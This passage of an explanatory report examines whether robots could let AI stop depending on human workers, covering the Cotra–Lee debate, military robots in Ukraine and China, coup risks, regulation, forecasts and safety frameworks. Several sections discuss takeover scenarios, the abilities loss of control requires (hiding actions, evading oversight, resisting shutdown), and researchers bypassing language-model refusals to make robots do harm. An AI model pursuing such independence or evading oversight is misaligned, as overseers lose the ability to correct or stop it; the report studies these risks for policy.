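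Cotra and Lee disagree partly because Cotra thinks control software limits robots more than their bodies do. Lee thinks existing robot bodies have inadequate hands, use too much energy, wear out too quickly and cost too much to repair. His experience with delivery robots makes him expect long delays after a prototype works. He compares robots to aircraft, which outperform birds in some ways, although nobody can build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Conventional manufacturing may also have no equivalent to the way a cut finger heals.

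Results from 2026 support both of them. GPT-6 Astra made an existing robot arm more useful without robot training, but the robots assembling AI test trays missed their targets even with specially made fingers.

Cotra and Lee disagree less about manufacturing. Cotra asks whether yearly doubling could be extrapolated if robots had bodies as good as people's, and Lee agrees that growth becomes predictable once a suitable product is in production. He doubts this trend has begun, because a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week isn't a suitable product. Production capacity alone wouldn't rule out Cotra's date, since Denain and Rivière think factories could be making millions of humanoids a year by the end of 2030 if the robots become very useful soon.

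They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. The factories rely on thousands of people in Taiwan who know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. An AI system might have the same trouble even with excellent robots.

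Cotra has two answers. Companies could train AI on this knowledge while the experts are still at work, because automating their jobs would be profitable. A sufficiently capable AI system could also read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. The first answer is more convincing, because AI would probably enter the factories gradually and could learn from the experts for years. Trial and error could be slow. If it took three months to make and test a batch of chips, ten corrections that each depended on the last would take two and a half years.

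Lee isn't sure companies would gain much by automating these jobs. Clara Collier, who interviewed the two for Asterisk, points out that countries trying to build more chip factories often lack trained workers. Cotra adds that TSMC isn't expanding fast enough for the demand she expects, so there would be strong pressure to automate.

Cotra's ten-year forecast requires very rapid automation. Even if the amount of AI didn't grow, the number of people it needs would have to halve about every nine months to fall from 30 million to 3,000 in ten years. Full self-sufficiency would require that number to reach zero, and the last jobs would probably be the hardest to automate. Ten years therefore looks early, although a general-purpose robot could take over many of these jobs at once. Lee's forecast also seems too confident, since it gives two decades of AI research less than a 10% chance of solving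 problems that roboticists have already misjudged, as Benjie Holson did with his household challenge.

A later post in Planned Obsolescence explains why Cotra expects AI to reach this point so soon. She thinks that within the next couple of years, AI will be able to make some progress in AI research without people. About two years after that, removing the AI would slow research more than removing the people would, and within another year human researchers would only get in the way. The resulting systems would learn physical skills from far less data, so the main work left would be building robots and deploying AI widely enough.

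Software has already improved faster than she expected. In March 2026, only two months after making her predictions for the year, she wrote that she had underestimated AI again, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026). Progress in software doesn't tell us how soon robots will be able to maintain a chip factory. If software continues to advance faster than robots, there could be years in which AI is much better than people at research but still needs human workers to keep it running.

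### Small machines that copy themselves

AI might become self-sufficient without humanoids. Cotra thinks a superintelligent system could direct people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Bacteria already copy themselves, so such machines don't seem to violate any law of physics. But bacteria don't run AI software or repair power lines, and somebody would have to design machines that could do this work or make it unnecessary.

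Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, expect such an AI to stop needing human workers quickly. Their best guess is that it would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. Lee replies in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* that this conflicts with another part of their argument. They say AI models are too complex for anyone to design in detail, so developers have to grow them through training and often get surprising results. Lee argues that living things are similarly complex, and that even a very intelligent designer would need slow experiments to find out whether a new organism worked.

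Lee's reply makes a one-week breakthrough doubtful but doesn't rule out one that takes a few years. If small machines did come first, AI could stop depending on people while humanoids were still scarce and clumsy, so counting robots would give little warning. People might still notice the early experiments, which would have to happen in laboratories.

### When people depend on AI

People can also come to depend on AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes companies and armed forces that use AI to keep up with competitors, then need more AI to keep up with the faster pace. Eventually, switching it off could be as disruptive as shutting down a power grid. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may still have the legal right and physical access to stop an AI system but no workable way to do without it. Backup systems and staff who keep their old skills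 would make stopping it easier.

Dependence on AI can begin in offices and financial markets, without any robots. Robots would extend it to farms, water supplies and hospitals. People would then lose bargaining power as well as skills, because strikes have little effect when machines can do the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) warns that AI might outbid people for land and energy, and that an economy built around AI might stop maintaining the infrastructure people need to survive, which could harm them even if AI never attacked anyone.

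The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* found that current systems can't yet cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). AI would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. None of these abilities requires a robot, though robots would give AI more access to the physical world.

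*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes David Dalrymple, who expects an irrecoverable loss of control within one to five years, through economic competition or AI's psychological hold on people, but human extinction only after 10 to 20 years. The dates are one person's judgement, but the order follows from what each outcome requires. AI can gain influence through software and willing people, but to kill everyone and survive afterwards, it would need machines that can replace human workers.

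People might be able to keep AI dependent on them for longer, which *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* lists as an open research question. One reader of Understanding AI proposed banning robots with enough dexterity to maintain computers and power lines. Another would allow repair robots but forbid controlling them over the internet, and would have one person on site supervise up to ten robots. That would cost less than a ban but would be harder to enforce, because inspectors can judge a robot's dexterity more easily than they can tell whether it has a wireless connection.

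## Armed robots, concentrated power and accidents

Robots can do serious harm by obeying the people who control them or by making mistakes, even if AI never turns against its makers. Armies already use robots in large numbers, and at least one intruder has gained access to thousands of robots inside people's homes.

### Ground robots and drones in Ukraine

Ukraine's ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, about a thousand a day and four times as many as in January, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The vast majority were simple supply runs. Russian drones have made it almost impossible to drive ordinary vehicles near the front, so soldiers send robots instead. They also use robots to evacuate the wounded, lay and clear mines, and attack Russian positions.

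Units earn points for each successful mission and can spend them on equipment, so they have a reason to overcount missions. But Ukraine's orders have also grown. It ordered more than 22,000 ground robots in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, according to *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026). Russia also uses ground robots. Фраза's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026) reports Ukraine's claim to have hit 4,073 of them by late November.

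People still steer most of these machines. In April 2026, President Zelensky announced that Ukrainian forces had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) compares this with a similar operation in December 2024, in which people controlled the ground robots remotely. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) reports a Ukrainian unit's later claim that one of its robots drove nearly 20 kilometres by itself, along a route that soldiers had scanned with a laser. That is progress in driving, but the robot didn't have to choose a target. The article adds that ground robots carry out at most 0.3% of medical evacuations.

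Flying drones have more automation. With terminal guidance, software steers the drone on its final approach, so it can still hit its target if jamming cuts the pilot's radio link. A study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research organisation, found that this raised hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%, according to The Decoder. One or two drones could then do the work of eight or nine, and one company's guidance module costs only $50 to $100. CSIS also found that no system in Ukraine could find, select and attack targets entirely by itself.

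A later account is hard to reconcile with that finding. In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), a weapons expert says Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards an area over 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto military targets as they find them. These are autonomous weapons if nobody approves the individual strikes, but the account leaves that unclear. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects armies to keep needing operators, partly because a drone that makes a navigation error during a 200-kilometre flight could attack civilians or its own side.

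None of this requires legs or dexterous hands. Robots have become important in war even though they are far less capable than the ones companies want for factories and homes.

### Norinco's humanoid

A humanoid might be useful inside buildings, where it could climb stairs, open doors and handle explosives. On 2 or 3 December 2026 (reports differ), Chinese state television showed a humanoid made by Norinco, a state-owned arms company. La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) describes it crawling under obstacles, placing a dummy demolition charge and gesturing to three four-legged robots. In another scene, a reporter put on a motion-capture suit and a humanoid copied her movements as she made them.

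A company spokesman said the robot could also patrol by itself, but nobody has independently verified this. The Chinese military commentator Song Zhongping said it still needed an operator to get around obstacles, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal. The gesture to the other robots isn't evidence of autonomy, since an operator or a script could have produced it.

Reuters reviewed more than 100 Chinese military documents, company materials and academic studies and found growing interest in military humanoids, but no evidence that an operational unit had an armed one (*From dance floor to war*, The Indian Express). A 2025 paper from a Chinese military university described a scenario in which six robots help troops clear a building room by room. The paper predicted that the equipment would be available in five to ten years, but didn't explain how the robots should treat civilians. In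 June 2026, the Chinese army budgeted about $300,000 for a system to record and label data for humanoids, which suggests that it faces the same shortage of training data as commercial developers.

The US Army has also held a competition for military humanoids, with up to $1.25 million available for later contracts. These are small sums for large armed forces. A Taiwanese defence researcher told Reuters that robots with wheels, tracks or four legs would generally be cheaper than humanoids and easier to use in large numbers for simple reconnaissance and supply missions, and the war in Ukraine supports her view.

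### Who decides to fire

The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians and on fighters who are surrendering. A surrender can be hard to recognise, because the same movement may mean different things in different situations. The International Committee of the Red Cross doubts that autonomous weapons could judge such situations reliably. The Russian soldiers in the April operation surrendered to machines, but people were presumably watching through the cameras.

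The American armed forces require legal review, realistic testing and "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force. China's defence ministry said in March 2026 that AI weapons should remain under human control. Both statements leave room for interpretation, because a person who approves an area and a type of target exercises some control, but much less than one who approves each shot.

Governments have not agreed on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, they agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots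 End Without Binding Agreement* explains that decisions require consensus, so a single country can block them.

### Soldiers who cannot refuse

Seizing a state by force usually requires many people to carry out orders, and soldiers and police can refuse. If a coup needs ten army units and each independently has a 90% chance of obeying, the chance that all ten obey is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Real units watch one another, so one public refusal may cause several more. An army of autonomous robots would remove this obstacle, because the plotters would need only the people who control the software.

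Robots could also help a government stay in power. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a policy paper on robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that robots could watch people constantly and back up an authoritarian government with threats of violence. The paper mentions a coup only briefly. Robots may be easier to use for staying in power than for a coup, because a government can buy them openly and introduce them over several years.

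Robots would remove the restraint of human refusal, but such refusal has often failed to stop violence. In Beijing in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters, but the army replaced him and the attack went ahead.

Today's military robots have human operators, who can also refuse orders. If 10,000 robots need one operator each, a plotter still has to persuade 10,000 people. If one person can supervise 100 robots, the plotter needs only 100 people and can choose them for their loyalty. The number of people needed per robot is therefore a better measure of this danger than the number of robots. That count should include the technicians who repair and charge the machines, although they might not know about the plan until too late.

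Designers could make robots refuse unlawful orders, or require several institutions to approve the use of force. Robots built this way could be more reliable than soldiers, who may be afraid to disobey. But anyone able to replace the software could remove these safeguards, so control over updates would have to be divided too. Such a system would be much easier to set up before one person or agency commands a large robot force.

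A successful coup also requires cooperation from officials, banks and utilities. Occupying a parliament with robots doesn't make tax inspectors work, and another part of the armed forces may have its own robots. These obstacles make a coup by a handful of people unlikely with present machines, but they become weaker if AI can also do the officials' work.

### Outgrowing a rival

A country might also gain power over others without attacking anyone, by being the first to build factories in which robots make more robots. If two countries start from the same size and their robot stocks double every T years, a country that starts L years earlier stays ahead by a factor of

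2^(L/T)

A head start matters more when doubling is faster. These are the results for a head start of two years:

| Doubling time | Robots in the leading country for each one in the other |
|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 2 |
| 1 year | 4 |
| 6 months | 16 |

Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of about a year for robots. At that rate, a country with a two-year lead would have four times as many robots as the second country, and could use them to make weapons as well as factories. If growth kept accelerating, the gap would widen further before the second country caught up with the technology.

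But some countries start with larger industries than others. If industry doubles in size every year, a country whose industry is four times as large as a rival's can start two years later and still catch up. This gives China an advantage, because its companies made about 95% of the humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, according to an estimate by BofA Global Research. However, the market is still small, and few of the robots do factory work.

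Rivals can also buy robots or copy them. Reuters found that the Chinese company Unitree had based the designs of its best-selling robot dogs on innovations funded by the US military. American manufacturers could likewise copy Chinese designs. Stolen control software would be even easier to copy.

A fast-growing country would still need imported materials, which other countries could withhold. A nuclear-armed rival could probably deter an invasion even with far fewer robots, and it might threaten war before the gap became too large. Rapid growth could therefore make a conflict more likely without giving the faster-growing country a safe way to win it. The argument for a decisive advantage is strongest if doubling takes months and the technology stays secret, but neither is true today.

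### Accidents and misuse

Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that industrial injuries rose after companies introduced AI-controlled robots, but this isn't enough to show that the robots caused the increase. A company that buys robots may also make its employees work faster, and they could then strain their backs without any contact with a robot. A fair comparison would count injuries per hour worked and separate collisions with robots from other causes.

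Robots can be dangerous even without faulty motors or badly written rewards. In one of the paper's examples, a humanoid puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it doesn't understand what will happen. A group of robots might also block one another and run into people while trying to get free.

Rare mistakes become common when there are many robots. If a robot makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours, a million robots working 20 hours a day would make 2,000 such mistakes every day. A short trial with a few robots would probably reveal none.

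The best-documented case of misuse involves spying. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) describes how someone remotely accessed thousands of foreign-made robots in American homes, reportedly as many as 7,000. According to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026), the weakness exposed the robots' camera feeds and maps of the rooms. A similar weakness in a robot with strong arms could let an intruder move things or hurt someone.

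Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, which should offer some protection when such a model directs a robot. But researchers have shown that people can bypass these refusals and make commercially available robots perform harmful physical tasks.

Deciding when to refuse a request is also harder for a robot than for a chatbot. Pouring from a kettle is dangerous if there is a hand underneath instead of a cup, so a robot has to consider both the request and what its cameras show. It may also have to stop halfway when somebody moves. Perlo and colleagues found few safety tests for robots compared with the many for AI systems that exist only on computers. They want tests that cover the whole process, from the image and instruction to the resulting movement.

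### Rules for robots that work near people

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, passed in 2023 and due to apply from January 2027, is the most relevant general law that Perlo and colleagues examine. It covers hazards such as unsafe materials, faulty emergency stops and people getting trapped inside a machine. It also mentions machines with "self-evolving behaviour" and varying levels of autonomy. Manufacturers must show that their products meet the requirements, in some cases through tests by an independent body.

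Under the regulation, a machine must not "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". Engineers can easily check this for a robot arm behind a fence, but the rule's meaning is much less clear for a household robot advertised as able to do almost anything in any room. People must also always be able to correct a machine to keep it safe, but Perlo and colleagues point out that this could mean stopping it, changing its actions as it works or sending it new software.

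The EU's AI Act also covers some of these machines. The Machinery Regulation requires companies to keep data about safety decisions for a year, while the AI Act requires them to keep records from high-risk systems for at least six months. A company could satisfy both by keeping everything for a year, although Perlo and colleagues call the requirements contradictory. The overlap still burdens manufacturers, who have to work out which requirements apply to each part of a robot.

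International standards give engineers more detailed guidance. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482 covers service robots, including those in homes. Neither was written mainly for machines that have to balance. Cutting the power usually makes an arm bolted to the floor safe, but it may make a standing humanoid fall on someone nearby. The International Organization for Standardization has therefore begun work on ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. China released its own system of standards for humanoids in February 2026, which *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) cites.

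Companies can usually ignore such standards unless a law or a customer requires them. Perlo and colleagues want governments to require safety tests and certification before people can use these robots in public. That would help with faults that appear in a test, but a robot that receives new software every month might need retesting after each update.

Governments also need rules for who pays when a certified robot injures someone. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a designated company, typically the manufacturer or fleet operator, legally responsible while a car drives itself. Responsibility is harder to assign for a home robot, because the injury might result from the original design, a later update by another company or the owner's instructions.

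### Import bans and export licences

The United States has acted faster on where robots are made than on how safely they move. On 28 July 2026, the FCC (2026), the American communications regulator, added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its list of equipment that threatens national security. New models of listed devices can't receive the authorisation that most electronics need before anyone can import or sell them.

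The official text applies to every foreign country, whatever the manufacturer's nationality, although journalists often call the rule a ban on Chinese humanoids. According to Sidley's analysis, it also covers four-legged inspection robots, delivery robots, mobile warehouse robots and some household machines. The Department of War can exempt products it considers safe. Reuters' *Trump administration bans Chinese humanoid robots* (2026) reports that many non-Chinese suppliers are likely to receive exemptions, so in practice the rule may come close to the ban journalists describe.

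The rule is also narrower than a complete ban. It doesn't restrict purchases by the federal government. According to an FCC fact sheet, shops can keep importing and selling models that are already authorised, and owners can keep using them. The weaknesses in robots already on sale therefore remain, and a robot made in the United States could have the same ones without breaking the rule. The rule's main effects will probably be to keep new Chinese models out of the American market and encourage companies to build robots elsewhere.

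China is introducing its own export restrictions, which will require a licence for some advanced walking robots from 29 December 2026, including those that combine legs and wheels, according to CNews' *Китай выпустил человекоподобного робота-солдата* (2026). The commerce ministry cited possible military uses in reconnaissance and handling explosives. If officials refuse many licences, other countries will find it harder to catch up by buying Chinese robots and taking them apart.

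## How forecasts and safety frameworks take robots into account

Import bans and export licences cover robots that companies already sell. To prepare for more capable ones, governments and AI developers need forecasts, but many of the best-known forecasts of advanced AI leave robots out. Two forecasters can give dates for advanced AI that are years apart because only one requires the AI to perform physical tasks.

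### A question with a robot and one without

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, has two popular questions about general AI. An older wording of the first, about "weakly general" AI, appears in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. A single system has to meet four conditions:

- It passes a conversation test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for chatbots.
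- It scores at least 90% on puzzles about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.
- It does as well as a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages.
- It learns the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

A program could do all of this without a body. The second question, about the "first general AI system", has a harder conversation test. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the question, the test lasts two hours and includes images and audio, and judges try to expose the machine. The system must also answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems, and, when connected to suitable robot hardware, assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, such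 as a 1:8 scale kit of a Ferrari racing car.

One successful assembly is enough, so the robot doesn't have to be fast, cheap or reliable. The question can also resolve without a public demonstration if the developers credibly state that their system meets the conditions.

| Question | Median in July 2026 | Median in late October 2026 | Middle half of the October forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | August 2028 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
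| First general AI system | October 2032 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

Between 1,800 and 1,900 people had made forecasts on each question. Both dates moved closer, and the gap between them shrank from about four years to about three.

The robot test can't explain the whole gap, because the second question also has a harder conversation test. A system has to meet every condition, so the last one it meets sets the date. If forecasters expect no system to pass the two-hour conversation test until 2030, removing the model car would barely change their answer. The exam and programming questions are probably much easier for frontier models than either of these tests. To measure the effect of the robot test alone, Metaculus would have to ask the second question both with and without the model car.

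Metaculus users' median estimate is that the first superintelligent AI will arrive 28 months after weakly general AI, which would mean January 2030 if weakly general AI came in September 2027. That is ten months before the median date for the system that can build the car. Medians from separate questions don't add up exactly, and only 357 people answered this one, so the groups who answered the different questions may disagree. But the order fits the view that AI software will speed up before robots matter.

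### Definitions limited to office work

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, leaves physical work out of its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system can cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

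The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for the forecasters with strong records. Both dates are more than 15 years later than Metaculus's date for a system that can assemble a model car. A definition that leaves out robots can therefore be much harder to meet than one that includes them, because "every occupation" covers far more than a few tests. The experts may also be too cautious. In the same survey, they expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, but a model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

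The institute has also asked its panel to choose among scenarios for 2030 that do include robots. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that even the slowest scenario describes something close to AGI. That scenario's factory example is much less ambitious, with machines doing precise, repetitive work that requires little adaptability, such as handling silicon wafers, as they already routinely do in chip plants. Someone who expects rapid progress in software and slow progress in robots may find that no scenario fits.

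Other forecasts leave out physical work or don't define their target. FutureSearch tracks how individual researchers change their forecasts and compares predicted dates for automating most "purely cognitive labor". The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027". In the Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), Jason Lee points out that the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody can tell whether the prediction involves robots.

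### Robots in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, robots arrive after superintelligence. AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027 and have automated most cognitive work by 2028. Superintelligent AI then designs new robots, and companies convert car factories to make them in special economic zones with few regulations. By the middle of 2028, factories in the scenario make a million robots a month, counting humanoids, self-driving vehicles and factory machines. In one of the two endings, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, once robots can run the economy without people.

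A million robots a month is 12 million a year, more than Denain and Rivière consider plausible for humanoids even by the end of 2030 with people managing the expansion. The scenario's figure includes machines other than humanoids, but it still depends on superintelligent managers building factories and gearbox plants far faster than people have.

The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, now publishes regular updates. The main milestone in its April 2026 update was an "automated coder", an AI system that can replace an AI company's programmers. According to Jason Lee, Kokotajlo's date for this is 2028, compared with early 2027 for a similar system in the original scenario. The milestone requires no robots, so the forecast could come true on time even if robots still have trouble plugging in server cables. But a delay in software would probably delay the scenario's robots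 too, because its superintelligent AI has to design them.

### Questions about robots themselves

Epoch AI and Metaculus released a series of questions about robots in April 2026. The mid-October forecasts below come from *Questions by exmateriae*, a list of questions posted by a Metaculus user.

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| When can commercially available robots build IKEA furniture on their own? | November 2029 | 32 |
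| When can commercially available robots build a personal computer on their own? | February 2030 | 23 |
| When can general-purpose robots build a small house on their own? | August 2032 | 16 |
| What share of high-precision gearboxes will Chinese companies ship by the end of 2030? | 67% | 11 |
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 60% chance | 21 |
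| Will any armed force deploy 5,000 four-legged robots in a conflict zone before 2031? | 40% chance | 62 |
| Will Russian or Ukrainian forces deploy a million ground robots in one year before 2031? | 25% chance | 40 |

So few people answered these questions that one or two new forecasts could move a median date by months. In June, the median forecast from 19 people on Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* was August 2030. The October median, from 23 people, was six months earlier.

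The forecast date for furniture assembly implies rapid progress. When Rivière and Denain reviewed robot skills in February 2026, the closest demonstration was of a robot holding one type of plank in place while a person drove all the screws. No robot had tried to connect all the cables inside a computer case, although the battery maker CATL claimed that humanoids plugged flexible cables into battery packs with 99% reliability.

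The forecast for building a house matters more for AI development, because a robot that can build a house has some of the skills needed to build a data centre. Its median date is almost two years after Metaculus's date for the first general AI system. The forecasters therefore seem to expect a considerable delay between an AI system that can assemble a model car once and robots that can work on a building site.

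Few forecasters seem to expect an industrial explosion soon after AGI. On Metaculus, the median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.4% a year, which would double output in just under ten years. Only 35 people answered, and the forecast is for growth in monetary value rather than physical production, but it is far below the yearly doubling that Davidson and Hadshar describe.

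### What safety frameworks measure

The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks in which they describe which capabilities would be dangerous and what safeguards each one requires. In their 2025 versions, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had no threshold for general skill with robots. All three had thresholds for help with biological or chemical weapons and for automating AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had thresholds for cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind had one for manipulating people. The companies revise these documents often, so later versions may differ.

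Anthropic and OpenAI have set thresholds for AI research that AI could cross without a robot, because they concern work on computers. Anthropic set one of its thresholds at the point where AI could do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. OpenAI set its highest at fully automated AI research. One sign it would look for is a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

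OpenAI's highest level for biological and chemical risk was the closest thing to a threshold for robots. A model connected to laboratory equipment could reach it by making a dangerous biological agent from start to finish without human help. Google DeepMind tests whether its robot models recognise unsafe instructions, but those tests measure caution, not how much harm a robot could do.

### Whether to add a robot threshold

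One argument for a threshold is that a model below the existing thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks can still become more dangerous when a customer connects it to a capable robot. Developers could test for this before release, since general models such as GPT-6 Astra can now operate robot arms without robot training. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* lists monitoring, isolating and shutting down an AI system with a body as unsolved research problems. A developer can contain software by cutting its network connection, but that may not be enough if the software controls a robot that can walk to another computer.

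However, it is hard to say where the threshold should be. The same note raises the question of whether dexterity, long periods of unsupervised work, self-repair or coordination between robots matters most for safety. A robot that can fold any shirt has many of the skills it would need to handle a weapon, so a dexterity threshold would cover a lot of harmless work. Test results also depend on the tasks and tools, which is why Astra's scores differed so much between studies.

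A developer also doesn't control how many robots other companies build, and for dangers such as a robot army, the number of robots matters more than a model's skill. OpenAI's 2025 framework gave priority to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. A robot army would be a severe risk, but not a sudden one as long as factories take months or years to build. If software advances first, a model might cross the existing thresholds for AI research long before robots are common.

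A narrow threshold therefore makes more sense than a general one. Before release, a company could test whether its model can complete a standard laboratory procedure using commercial equipment, without anyone correcting its mistakes. The danger from this ability doesn't depend on there being millions of robots. Governments and independent analysts are better placed to monitor general dexterity and robot production, which depend on many companies.

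### What to track

Success in unfamiliar settings is probably the best measure of a robot's abilities. Rivière and Denain advise against assuming that a robot can cope with new objects or places unless somebody has demonstrated it. Their furniture test is a good model, because the robot can't have trained on the product it builds and can take at most four times as long as an average person. Testers could take one unchanged robot to 50 unfamiliar workplaces and record its success rate, how often it needed help and how long it took to set up. Even 50 sites would give only a rough estimate, since a robot that succeeded at 45 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 79% to 96%.

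If robots' success rates jumped sharply soon after the release of a new frontier model, without new robot data, that would suggest that progress in software can quickly make robots capable. If success rates rose only as companies recorded more demonstrations, the sceptics' slower timetable would look more likely.

Robot hands need a separate measure. In their debate, Cotra and Lee agree that hands are worth watching, and Cotra wants a graph of how they improve over time. She also asks whether $100 million would be enough to build a great hand, which would show whether the obstacle is knowledge or money. A skilled person could operate a hand remotely to test it separately from its software. If the person can't do a task, such as replacing a part in a chip-making machine, better AI alone probably won't help, which would support the sceptics. If the person succeeds and the AI system fails, the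 problem is the software, which would support Cotra's view that software is the main limit.

Cost is easy to misjudge from the price of a robot. In July 2026, 112 people gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030, according to Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning*. The forecast on Metaculus had been 45% in October 2025. But an employer cares about a different number:

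cost per hour of human work replaced = (price + repairs + supervision) / (hours worked × speed relative to a person)

Suppose a robot costs $20,000, needs another $20,000 of repairs and supervision, and works for 5,000 hours at a quarter of a person's speed. Each hour of human labour it replaces then costs $32, compared with about $20 for an American manual worker. Halving the robot's price would reduce that cost only to $24, while doubling its working life with no extra repairs or supervision would reduce it to $16. To calculate this cost for real robots, people would need makers to publish how often the robots break down and how many hours of human help they need. A steep fall in the cost would favour the view that robots can remove the physical limits on growth.

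Production figures are most useful when they show what customers do with the robots. Repeat orders from factories are better evidence of useful work than sales to theme parks. Cotra and Lee disagree about which robots to count. Lee would watch humanoids, because he expects specialised machines to leave the last few tasks to people. If robots improved rapidly but companies made few humanoids, he would conclude that human workers were still essential. Cotra would count any machine that takes over work in AI's supply chain.

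Cotra suggests that analysts could start to estimate how many people the AI supply chain still needs by multiplying the number of workers in each industry by the share of its output that goes to AI. A power industry with a million workers that sold 3% of its electricity to data centres would count as 30,000 workers. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra, doubts that anyone can separate AI's suppliers so neatly from the rest of the economy, since chips also depend on mines, transport and thousands of minor components.

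The total number of workers could also rise while automation advances. If the amount of AI hardware tripled in a year and each unit needed half as many workers, the industry would employ 1.5 times as many people. Analysts should therefore track workers per unit of computing power and estimate the smallest group that could keep a fixed number of AI systems running. A rapid fall in both numbers would support Cotra's early date for AI that needs no human workers. If progress in AI software kept accelerating while both stayed almost flat, that would support the view that software comes first. People would then still have some leverage over AI.
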